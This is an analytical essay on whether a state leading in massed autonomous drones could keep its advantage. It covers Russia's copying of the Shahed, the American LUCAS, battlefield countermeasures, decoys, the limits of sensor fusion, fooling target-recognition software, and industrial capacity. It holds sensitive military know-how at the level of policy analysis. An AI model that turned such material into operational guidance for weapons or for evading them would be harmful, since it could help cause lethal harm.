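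Protection against jamming, which Horowitz expected to slow copying, is also for sale. Drones resist jamming better when their satellite antennas have more elements. The antennas on Russia's Shahed copies had four elements in 2023, and by March 2025 a Chinese supplier was providing a version with 16, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. China has restrictions on selling such antennas to military users, but a journalist who posed as a Russian military contractor for Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) found that a Chinese manufacturer exported its antennas to Russia as farm equipment. The company let the journalist order a large shipment.

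The military scenario could still hold for software that directs a whole force. No army has software that can do this for tens of thousands of autonomous weapons, so nobody can say how quickly rivals would copy it. The argument for rapid copying is therefore strongest for individual weapons and much weaker for the large, coordinated forces that advocates such as Ferguson have in mind.

### From the Shahed to LUCAS

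The Shahed-136 is an Iranian drone that carries a warhead hundreds of miles and explodes on impact. Russia received its first shipment in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered a wreck on 13 September. Early in 2023 the Russian manufacturer agreed to a $1.75 billion "franchise deal" for 6,000 drones, according to Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024), in *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*. The price was about $290,000 a drone, many times what one now costs to build, but Russia was also buying the ability to make its own.

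Russia planned to start by assembling Iranian kits, then build its own airframes, and finally produce thousands of drones with little Iranian help. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that about a quarter of the kits arrived damaged, but satellite images in CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* suggest that regular production was under way by September 2023, 13 months after the first shipment. The factory finished the 6,000 drones about a year early and now makes more than 5,500 a month, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

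A second Russian factory, in Izhevsk, built its own version from 2023. It replaced the Iranian engine with Chinese ones copied from the same German design. By 2026 Russian engineers had improved the drone so much that Russia was reportedly sending it back to Iran, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares*.

Iran helped Russia, so the Russian case is better evidence about exports than about copying against an owner's will. The American copy had no such help. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, built the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, from a captured Iranian airframe, according to DroneXL (2026). The company may have as few as 15 employees. It won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, Steckler reports, and the drone first saw combat on 28 February 2026, in American strikes on Iran. Each drone costs about $35,000, according to DroneXL.

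LUCAS went from contract to combat in less than a year, which is very fast for an American weapon, but its development could be counted from an earlier date. SpektreWorks already made a target drone that imitated the Shahed for air-defence training, and *SpektreWorks LUCAS* (Parsch, 2025) describes LUCAS as most likely an armed version of it. Russia had also been attacking Ukraine with Shaheds for almost three and a half years before LUCAS flew in combat. The United States seems to have taken longer to decide it wanted such a weapon than to build one. A rival that recognises the need sooner could have its copy sooner. China showed one, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024.

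Production has also lagged behind design. The US Department of War said on 4 November 2026 that it had supplied American forces in the Middle East with over 1,300 one-way attack drones that year, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems* (2026). Russia's main factory makes about that many in a week. Days later, the robotics company Machina had a $9 million contract to prove it could build LUCAS drones in portable robotic factories (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*).

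### Copying the choice of target

The original Shahed flew to fixed coordinates, so it was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. There is less evidence on how quickly the ability to select targets spreads. Ukraine's test near Bakhmut took place around mid-2024, and by the summer of 2025 Ukrainian specialists were taking apart Russia's V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the V2U carried no radio equipment for an operator to control it and that observers had seen it choose targets independently. If Ukraine was first, its lead lasted about a year.

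Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov thought Russia had moved ahead in AI-powered drones. He has a reason to warn of a Russian lead, since he wants Ukraine to catch up, but such a lead is also awkward for a Ukrainian official to admit.

Ukraine's test was still secret, so Russia probably developed a similar method on its own. Both countries faced the same jamming and could buy the same chips. A leading country can't prevent this kind of diffusion by guarding its secrets.

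Secrets are hard to guard in any case. Horowitz expected espionage to matter most where computing costs kept other countries from training their own programs. A trained program is a file that a hacker can copy. The Shahed's makers could not keep even their business dealings private, and much of what outsiders know about the Russian factory comes from an Iranian company's leaked documents.

Rivals can also learn from wreckage. An army can't collect the drones that crash or fail to explode in enemy territory, so the more it launches, the more samples it gives away. LUCAS first flew in combat on 28 February, and an online video showed one lying in the Iraqi desert by 2 March, according to Militarnyi's *LUCAS*. Ukraine publishes details of the parts it finds in Russian weapons, including 35 electronic components from the new cruise missile. Wrecks can also contain software, such as the target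 list that investigators reported finding after the Zaporizhzhia attack. Encryption might have protected the list, but it would not have hidden the camera, the computer or the way the drone behaved.

### Groups without a state

The Houthis, a Yemeni insurgent movement that Iran supports, were the first to use the Shahed in combat. They launched it against Saudi Arabia in 2019, three years before Russia first used it, according to CSIS. That fits the theory, since the drone is cheap and a group can adopt it without retraining an air force or overruling fighter pilots.

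But a group that can obtain some drones can't necessarily obtain large numbers of them. The Russian complex has up to 116 buildings and housing for about 20,000 workers, and Russia was able to build it more than 1,000 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Few insurgents have anything comparable. They are more likely to depend on a sponsor or to assemble smaller weapons from commercial parts. If drones spread to such groups, a strong state would suffer greater losses in its victories, but the groups still wouldn't have an equal force.

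### Copying a drone and copying a force

A rival that copies the weapon still has to learn how to fight with it. Horowitz accepts this in his theory by defining a military innovation as a significant change in how a force behaves and fights, which a new machine does not bring about by itself. In 2018 he thought no use of AI yet met that definition. He also argued that a technology's effect on world politics depends much more on how organisations adopt it than on the technology itself.

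Some uses of AI, such as software that sorts drone footage, spread easily because they leave commanders and pilots in their usual roles. But replacing crewed aircraft with swarms would deprive many officers of their status and their route to promotion. Horowitz adds that weaker armies often imitate the visible form of stronger ones even when it does not suit them. A state that could afford a swarm might therefore keep buying a few advanced fighters because great powers have them.

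The American experience shows that organisation can lag far behind equipment. In 2023 the Pentagon launched its Replicator programme, promising several thousand autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, mostly loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each, and units received them without new guidance on how to use them, according to Steckler. LUCAS drones arrived much faster, but the US Army's plan for using them was still "taking shape" in October 2026, according to *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). A planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due by October 2027, 19 months after LUCAS was first used in combat.

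This seriously limits the case for rapid copying, and the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think imitation is even harder. But it does not necessarily protect whoever fields the weapon first. Horowitz thinks the leading military power is usually most at risk, because it has the most invested in the old way of fighting and may not notice that it has fallen behind. The advantage goes to whichever side reorganises first, which may be the copier. Russia's armed forces were neither young nor known for flexibility, yet CSIS found that they adopted designs from civilian engineers and volunteers once these had worked in battle. One Russian drone went from factory to launch in a week or less. A long war seems to make reorganising easier, whereas an army at peace can put it off for years.

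How quickly rivals could copy these weapons also depends on which country is ahead. The Institute for the Study of War assessed that Russia could not keep up its rate of drone production without Chinese components (Ukrinform, *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*). Chinese companies hold over 80 percent of the world drone market, and American manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. If the United States took the lead, its rivals could still buy parts from China, but if China led and strictly enforced its export controls, many rivals would first have to build their own supply of motors, batteries and simple chips.

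The main weakness of this argument is that copying takes time. Even with a willing seller and a factory far from the front, Russia took 13 months to reach regular production. Copying would therefore do little for a weak country that a sudden attack could defeat in three months. It would do more for a strong country that could see the threat coming. An attacker might hide its software until the first day of the war, as Ukraine hid its test for two years, and leave its rival no wreckage to study beforehand. Factories would be much harder to hide. CSIS used commercial satellite images to follow the growth of the Russian complex building by building.

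## The case that tactics and countermeasures would blunt them

Copying a weapon takes months or years, but an army under attack can hide, spread out and jam radio signals from the first day. According to the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, armies developed anti-aircraft defences during the First World War, soon after the first military aeroplanes appeared. If countermeasures against autonomous weapons are as effective, a state that leads in these weapons might fail to win even against rivals that have none.

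### Stephen Biddle and the modern system

Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army fights matters more to victory or defeat than its equipment. Shortly before the First World War, guns began to fire so fast and accurately that troops who crossed open ground together were likely to die. Armies adapted by developing what Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers take cover, conceal themselves and spread out. Small units advance on their own initiative while others fire at the enemy to make them take cover. Infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another, a practice called combined arms. Commanders also keep reserves and build defences in depth, so an attacker who breaks through one line meets another.

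*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) builds on this theory and quotes Biddle's claim that these techniques "sharply reduce vulnerability to even twenty-first century weapons and sensors". If he is right, a weapon that could devastate an army with its vehicles bunched on a road could achieve little against one that scatters them under trees.

In August 2023, 18 months into the war in Ukraine, Biddle compared its tank losses with those of the world wars in an article for Military Times:

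| Force and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it started with |
|---|---|
| Britain, four days at Amiens, 1918 | 98% |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Britain, three days of Operation Goodwood, 1944 | More than a third |
| Russia and Ukraine, first 18 months | More than half each |

Yearly losses can exceed 100 percent because factories replace tanks during the year. Losing half over 18 months is about a third a year, well below the German and Soviet rates. Few people in 1918 or 1943 concluded that the tank was obsolete, and Biddle saw no better reason to conclude it in 2023.

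Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery, which he assumed had caused 85 percent of Russian casualties. He estimated that Ukraine, even with drones to find targets and some guided shells, inflicted about eight casualties per hundred rounds fired, compared with about two in the First World War and three in the Second. He sees this as a steady rise of around 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year, and attributes the lack of a sudden jump to adaptation. For instance, Russia learned to jam the satellite signals that guide American HIMARS rockets, but he considers dispersal, cover and concealment more important.

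Both comparisons have weaknesses. A tank's chance of destruction depends on how often commanders expose it, so a low loss rate may mean either that tanks can survive drones or that armies keep them out of reach. Eight casualties per hundred rounds is four times the rate of the First World War, a large increase even if it came gradually. The estimate also relies on Ukraine's own count of Russian casualties, though if that count is too high, the true rate is lower, which would help Biddle's case.

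The artillery comparison is out of date, because casualties per shell are a poor measure of a war in which drones cause most of the casualties. On the podcast ChinaTalk, the analysts Rob Lee and Shashank Joshi later discussed why drones cause 80 percent of casualties in Ukraine. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Erik Davis disagrees with Biddle, arguing that cheap drones have transformed war because their numbers challenge the old principle of concentrating one's forces. Biddle would also expect armies to spread out as concentration became deadlier, so their disagreement is over whether that counts as a transformation.

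Biddle's point about combined arms has held up better. An assessment in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to better use of drones but much more to combining them with infantry, artillery and other tools.

Biddle does not think drones are easy to shoot down. When Saada, Thotli and colleagues (2025) asked him in *Office Hours @ TMP* about Europe's planned "drone wall" against Russia, he replied that defences against cheap drones must also be cheap, so their range will be short and a long border will need an enormous number of them. He expected "improved interception rates, but not perfect interception rates", at great expense. His case rests mainly on how armies behave under attack, so it would hold even if many drones got through.

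### Drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

Calcara and colleagues applied Biddle's theory to air warfare. From the 1960s, better radars and guided missiles made it extremely dangerous for an aircraft to be detected. Most aircraft can't take cover, and they stand out against an empty sky. A missile launcher on the ground can hide among trees or buildings, but it gives away its position when it switches on its radar. In this "hider-finder" competition, each side tries to find the other without being found. Success requires skilled crews, electronic warfare and good intelligence, which a military doesn't get by buying a drone.

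Calcara and colleagues tested the claim that drones have revolutionised war by studying western Libya (2019–2020), Syria (2011–2021) and Nagorno-Karabakh (2020). If the claim were true, drones should suffer few losses or strike successfully despite air defences, weaker sides should rely on them most, and ground combat should become unnecessary. Other writers had presented all three wars as proof of a drone revolution, so these effects should have appeared there.

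In Libya, the UN-recognised government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. At first its opponent, the Libyan National Army, halted the government's drone operations with Russian-made air defences. In November 2019 Turkey sent the government anti-aircraft missiles and an electronic-warfare system that blinded the opposing radars, and the strikes resumed. In May 2020 the Libyan National Army's crews switched off their radars, tracked the drones with optical sensors and shot down several, but too late to affect the outcome.

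Turkish drones did great damage around the Syrian city of Idlib in early 2020, while Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers through their hacked phones. Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when the Syrians switched from phones to paper messages. Drones became famous for helping Azerbaijan win in Nagorno-Karabakh, but Azerbaijan also had stronger forces than Armenia, Turkish reconnaissance and electronic warfare, and mercenaries on the ground.

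Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare* concludes that, across the three wars, drones were effective only when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker opponents, and that they did not win without troops on the ground. This is evidence against the hope that drones will make weak states equal to strong ones, but it leaves open the possibility that a strong state could use them to crush a weak one.

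The drones in the study were also very different from the autonomous weapons considered here. They were large, remotely piloted aircraft such as the Turkish TB2, in a class weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) covers only the same kind. Each side in Libya had 30 at most, and Turkey used about 20 in Syria, so no side could have tested whether thousands arriving together would exhaust a defence, as the salvo model predicts.

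Electronic warfare may be less effective against drones that need no satellite signal or radio link. An opponent who can't shoot such a drone down has to hide from it or deceive its software.

### The fog-of-war machine

RAND researcher Edward Geist expects AI to make such deception much easier. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe a "fog of war machine", software that plans deception automatically. According to ScienceBlog, the version in RAND's January 2026 report, which Geist co-wrote, would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic and move real troops when no satellite could see them. It would also deliberately reveal some real forces when that would add to the enemy's confusion.

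One way to produce the fakes is to train two programs against each other. The first generates imitation sensor readings, the second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves using the other's results. This method already produces convincing portraits of people who don't exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think it could imitate the radar or heat signature of an important military target. An army could also produce readings that resemble nothing at all, which neither software nor human analysts could interpret.

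A side hiding its forces starts with an advantage because it knows where they are and how they look to a sensor. Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, adds that a state can test countermeasures by simulating attacks on its own forces, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures will be. The hider can also mix fake signals into its real radio traffic, which makes it hard for the enemy to collect reliable examples for training detection software.

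Geist and Blumenthal argue that armies haven't always relied on deception, despite its usefulness, because they planned it haphazardly. Even the British planners who convinced Germany in the Second World War that the Allies would land at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy worked this way. Commanders have also been reluctant to spend resources on tricks that an enemy might see through. Software could make the planning more systematic, though this was a 2019 forecast of what AI could do. Ryan and Singer, who visited Ukraine for their research, find in *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) that deception has become harder in one respect, because armies now fire large numbers of precise weapons at whatever military and commercial sensors detect.

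Cheap weapons also make decoys less effective. Suppose an army hides 100 tanks among 900 decoys, and the attacker cannot tell them apart but destroys whatever it attacks. It has to destroy ten objects, on average, for each real tank. Destroying a tank therefore costs $10 million with $1 million missiles but $200,000 with $20,000 drones, and the attacker could hit all 1,000 objects with drones for $20 million. A $5,000 decoy still wastes a drone worth four times as much, but the attacker may accept that expense.

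Geist and Blumenthal do not expect deception to favour defenders in general. Attackers can use it to hide where they will strike, so a state with massed autonomous weapons would have as much reason as its opponent to build a fog-of-war machine.

### What better sensors can and cannot do

An attacker might hope to see through the deception by combining data from satellites, radars and drones (sensor fusion). RAND's researchers doubt that this will ever make the battlefield transparent, partly because no computer can use information it doesn't have. If a decoy and a tank give the same reading on every sensor, the chance that any one of the 1,000 objects is a tank stays at 10 percent, however intelligent the software is.

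A new sensor can break the tie. Suppose it flags 90 percent of the tanks but only 10 percent of the decoys:

chance that a flagged object is a tank = (0.9 × 100) / (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 900) = 50%

The defender can respond with more decoys. With 8,100 decoys, the sensor flags 810 of them along with the 90 tanks, and the chance that a flagged target is a tank falls back to 10 percent. A defender who can afford nine times as many decoys can therefore cancel the benefit of a sensor that is nine times as likely to flag a tank as a decoy.

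An essay in War on the Rocks objects that uncertainty isn't fundamental to war, and that strategists emphasize it because of human physical and mental limits. This objection applies when analysts overlook or misread data they already have, but not when two objects produce the same data.

RAND's other argument concerns computation. Several sensors may each report a group of vehicles without revealing which report belongs to which vehicle, so software has to match the reports. If two sensors each see the same ten vehicles, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match them. A third sensor raises the number to (10!)², about 13 trillion. For N vehicles and L sensors, the formula is:

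possible matchings = (N!)^(L − 1)

For two sensors, a standard method finds the best match without checking every possibility, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of vehicles. For three or more, the problem is NP-hard, according to *On Communication-Efficient Multisensor Track Association via Measurement Transformation* (2023), so no known method always finds the best match in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Faster computers help, but the largest and most difficult cases can still take too long.

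In practice, NP-hardness is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it describes the worst cases. Lin points out that the battles a commander faces may be much easier. A computer can solve small cases exactly, and good approximations may be enough for large ones. The 2023 paper breaks the problem into a series of two-sensor problems that a computer can solve quickly. Approximations make mistakes, however. *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an approach that can split one object into several when there are more than three sensors. An attacker using it might send three drones after one tank, which would waste drones but would not defeat the attack.

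An intelligent enemy can try to create cases that approximations handle badly, and Geist and Blumenthal warn that it might exploit the resulting errors. But an army that only needs to destroy most of an opponent's vehicles can tolerate errors, and a drone that attacks the first fuel tank its camera recognises may not need sensor fusion. Missing information is the more serious limit, because it affects easy problems as well as hard ones. Both limits matter most to an attacker who has to find every target.

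### Fooling narrow software

A narrow recognition program sorts images into the categories it learned in training. Kallenborn explains in *Swords and Shields* that a program able to recognise a tank on a sunny day may miss it in fog or snow, or when a tree covers part of it. Deliberate changes as small as stickers on a stop sign have misled a self-driving car. Kallenborn thinks this unreliability may favour defenders, since they can more easily alter the ground where the weapons operate.

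A human pilot who sees an odd-looking tree moving across a field may suspect that it isn't a tree. A program with no category for suspicious objects can only assign the object to one of its existing categories or ignore it. US Marines exploited this weakness when they got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

Training data also go out of date. An American veteran serving in Ukraine's army told Lawfare that someone who had left the front a week earlier was already behind in drone warfare. Images of enemy vehicles taken several months ago may not show their latest camouflage or armour. Once engineers have retrained the software, though, they can install the update in every new drone.

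Drones that run the same software make the same mistakes. Suppose each drone has a 30 percent chance of hitting its target. If the drones miss for unrelated reasons, the chance that ten in a row all miss is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. But if a new camouflage pattern defeats their shared software, all ten will miss. Larger numbers can compensate for random errors, which is a major part of the case for mass, but not for an error that every drone makes. An owner could protect against this by using several different programs and sensors, but would lose some of the savings from mass production.

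People can be easier to fool than AI. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, Peter Layton judges that AI finds objects hidden in a cluttered background better and much faster than humans do, but that this ability is not robust. The Atlantic Council considers humans the most vulnerable element of military AI because they fall for phishing and have cognitive biases. Narrow software is probably harder than people to fool with ordinary camouflage, but easier to fool once the enemy has captured it and found a trick that works.

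### What hiding costs

A countermeasure can preserve an army but leave it unable to move or attack. Calcara and colleagues describe a version of this in air warfare, called virtual attrition, in which a weapon reduces an opponent's effectiveness without destroying anything. Anti-aircraft missiles in Vietnam forced American aircraft to fly lower, where guns could reach them. Radar crews who fear attack may switch off their equipment, which disables their air defence even though every launcher is intact.

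The modern system has a similar drawback. A tank in a barn is safer than one in a field, but it cannot support an attack from there. Soldiers in groups of two or three are hard to kill in large numbers, but they have trouble gathering to capture a town. Frank Sobchak, a retired US Army colonel, argued in RFE/RL's *Ex-US Army Colonel Says Ukraine War On The Cusp Of An AI Revolution* that drones had produced a stalemate like that of the First World War, with Russia sometimes gaining just a square kilometre a day. Biddle's tank figures are also consistent with a stalemate, since tanks that rarely attack are less likely to be lost.

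Both armies in Ukraine have drones, so both have to disperse and hide. If only one side had massed autonomous weapons, its troops could still gather and advance while the enemy's had to hide. The attackers could isolate the scattered defenders and capture them group by group. Dispersal would save the defenders from rapid destruction, and they could still lay mines and set ambushes, but they might lose the territory they were hiding in. The attacker would need enough infantry to exploit its advantage, as the forces in Libya and Syria did.

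Dispersal also does little to protect a country's cities. Power stations, ports and oil refineries cannot be hidden in forests as brigades can, and decoys cannot protect them because their coordinates are public. The defender has to intercept the drones or repair the damage. An attacker that cannot find the opposing army may still try to force a settlement by bombing cities and infrastructure.

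## The case that industry and organisation would make a lead last

An attacker needs skilled crews and months of steady supply to wear down a country's power stations and air defences. Building factories and gaining experience may take much longer than copying a single drone. If so, a state could stay ahead for a decade even if it lost its monopoly on a weapon within a year.

### Why complex weapons resist copying

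Scholars of international politics have usually assumed that latecomers can catch up easily because they save the cost of research and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this was true around 1900 but no longer is. To copy a foreign weapon, a state needs the knowledge behind the design, as well as laboratories, machine tools and workers good enough to use it. All of these have become harder to get as weapons have become more complex.

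A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two of them may interfere with each other, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of parts:

pairs of parts = n(n − 1) / 2

A system with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the work. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. The Gillis' War on the Rocks article, *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, describes 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-35's code would contain about 33,000 defects.

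Precision is another obstacle to copying advanced weapons. Three loose screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to copy them.

Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people gain it through experience and cannot fully write it down. The United States once lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Recovering the method took ten years and more than $90 million. Over 6,000 engineers have worked on the F-35, so a single defector could not take this kind of knowledge about the aircraft abroad.

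### Germany and HMS Dreadnought

Gilli and Gilli test their theory on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship armed entirely with big guns. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships and was faster and better protected, so every existing battleship, including Britain's own, was out of date.

Germany was badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade's experience of building modern ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, opposed bigger ships because their cost might break up the political coalition that paid for his fleet. The navy had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Tirpitz also obstructed German research on turbines, the engines that gave the Dreadnought its speed.

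Germany still matched the ship within three to five years. By 1910–11 German companies were building turbines at least as good as British ones. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour that protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. The German navy bought a leading British instrument for aiming guns, tested it against its own and found little difference. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, by Gilli and Gilli's figures, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

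Accuracy in one battle also depends on training and visibility, so the Jutland figures are weaker evidence than the ships. But the explanation for Germany's success is convincing. Around 1900, the same machine tools and skills served many industries, so a country with good steelworks and chemical plants could use them to build warships. Germany found it harder to match the size of Britain's fleet, because it also had to pay for a large army.

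### China and the stealth fighter

In 2005 the United States put into service the F-22 Raptor, a stealth fighter that no other aircraft could match. China had started work on its own stealth fighter in the late 1990s, when the only combat aircraft its industry had built were based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

China had far more help than Germany had. Its military spending rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble modern jets.

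China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judge it clearly inferior. Its sides, its rear and the small extra wings near its nose reflect too much radar. China spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the one it intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. At an air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines. Copying did not save much money. The J-20 cost an estimated $100–120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22. Gilli and Gilli put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, though these prices give 16 to 30 percent.

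Even the country that developed a weapon can struggle to resume making it. The United States stopped building the F-22 in 2011, and in 2017 its Air Force found that restarting production would cost $10 billion.

The evidence on the J-20 has two weaknesses. It comes partly from anonymous sources and photographs, and the Gillis themselves write in War on the Rocks that a photograph reveals little about a modern aircraft except obvious design mistakes. It also ends in early 2019, and engines that were unreliable then may have improved since. Still, the American monopoly on such fighters lasted 12 years, and the lead in quality lasted longer.

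US Air Force analysts have recently explained that lead differently. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), they think China overrates the technology and that the United States succeeded by treating stealth as one part of an integrated air campaign. The US Air Force has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, China could copy the F-22 perfectly and still be behind.

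### Do cheap drones fit the theory?

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article, and the Gillis replied, in *Correspondence: Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (International Security, 2019). The disagreement is partly about Horowitz's earlier claims that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". The Gillis think this is wrong for advanced weapons. Horowitz regards stealth as an outlier, so the J-20's troubles do little to refute his general view.

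The Gillis also set a high standard by counting a copy as successful only if it matches the original's performance. They accept that a rival with a good countermeasure can do without a copy, but reply that a countermeasure only cancels the leader's advantage. A state that wants to control the air or send forces across an ocean needs the aircraft and ships themselves. This is a good answer to the question of who will become a great power, but a weaker one here, because a rival that cancels the advantage stops it from being decisive.

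Cheap drones mostly fall outside the theory because they are simple. Gilli and Gilli recall that self-taught mechanics in the 1900s could design and assemble aircraft engines in their own repair shops. Today's first-person-view drones are much closer in complexity to those engines than to an F-22. Even a tiny company was able to develop the LUCAS drone from Iran's Shahed. Guidance software is more complex than an airframe, but a rival can steal it or write its own.

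Larger autonomous aircraft fit the theory better. Gilli and Gilli expected autonomous vehicles to become more sophisticated and costly until they resembled crewed aircraft. In 2018 China displayed a mock-up of a stealth drone, the CH-7, which looked like an American design. The Gillis pointed out that such a drone needs larger and more complex software than a crewed fighter and would depend on a network of ships, satellites and skilled staff that performs only as well as its weakest part. Iran claimed to have copied an American stealth drone that crashed there, but the Gillis found no evidence that it had copied more than the frame, and the model Iran displayed had no landing gear.

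Massed autonomous weapons may not bring a lasting lead, because the drones that a state can afford in large numbers are the easiest to copy, and those that are harder to copy may be too expensive to mass-produce. The system that coordinates a large force could still be too complex for rivals to copy easily, if somebody builds one that works.

### Electricity and the Russian army

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe of the AI company DeepMind see a different source of lasting advantage, a strong civilian industry. General-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, keep improving, have uses in almost every field, and need changes in other technologies before they reach their full effect. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe argue that these technologies change military power slowly, through many small applications and more productive factories. Armed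 forces therefore benefit most if they can draw on a strong civilian industry.

They test this on electricity. Around 1900 many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon, such as a destructive ray. Armies and navies instead used it for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. The Dreadnought depended on it, because electrical communications and range finders let one control post direct all the heavy guns. But adoption was slow. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Factories in the United States did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions. Electricity's effect on production was greatest in the Second World War, when American industry built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany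 combined.

Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, and its electric mines were advanced enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them. But Russia had few electricians and relied on imports for transformers and measuring instruments. In 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders, partly because the Russians lacked the skills to encrypt them, and took 100,000 prisoners. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, used radio intelligence effectively throughout the First World War.

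To test whether Russia lagged because it was poorer or its officers were more conservative, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few non-military uses. Here Russia came much closer to Britain. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer, and its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with 15 for all British submarines in that sea. General backwardness is therefore a less likely explanation, but this is only one comparison between two countries, and Russia lost at Tannenberg for other reasons as well.

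In this comparison, narrow autonomous weapons are closer to the submarine. A drone that recognises fuel tanks has one use, as the submarine did, and a country with weak industry could adopt the submarine quickly. Ding and Dafoe think experts pay too much attention to autonomous weapons. They expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and manufacturing. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, its full military effect might not come until around the 2050s, though they note some evidence that such delays have become shorter.

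Their argument supports a lasting lead for a state that uses AI throughout its economy, and much of that AI may be general. It applies to narrow weapons only through manufacturing. This would include software that helps a factory make twice as many drones, even if the drones were ordinary.

Ding has since argued that the United States is better placed than China to benefit, because it is more likely to have AI specialists spread throughout its economy. Horowitz is less confident about the US armed forces. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but the government will be slow to adopt them, while China may make them later but adopt them faster.

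### Who can build the most drones

China has a strong civilian drone industry. Its companies dominate the world market and hold 90 percent of the American commercial market, according to Steckler. China is also on track to control the market for the simple chips that drones use for flight control, radio and sensors. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Jetson, but each drone needs more of the simple ones.

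Ukraine and Russia make drones in very large numbers from cheap Chinese parts. According to Steckler's August 2026 figures, Ukraine produces hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. Ferguson's estimate is higher. Neither country has the money or the advanced chip industry of the United States, so the size of an economy is a poor guide to how many drones it can make.

Labour costs are part of the explanation. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, and a job site lists $600 to $700 a month for skilled trades. Comparable American workers earn over $5,000. If a drone takes ten hours to assemble and people work 160 hours a month, the labour costs about $38 at a Ukrainian wage of $600 and about $313 at an American wage of $5,000. The extra $275 is a serious handicap for a drone that sells for $500 but hardly matters for one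 that sells for $35,000.

Parts matter more. The United States restricts Chinese components in its weapons, and one drone manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building in America "literally 100 times more expensive". That can't be true of drones in general, because the American LUCAS costs less than twice as much as a Russian copy of the Shahed. The claim may be closer to the truth for certain parts of the smallest drones, where China's mass production has pushed prices lowest.

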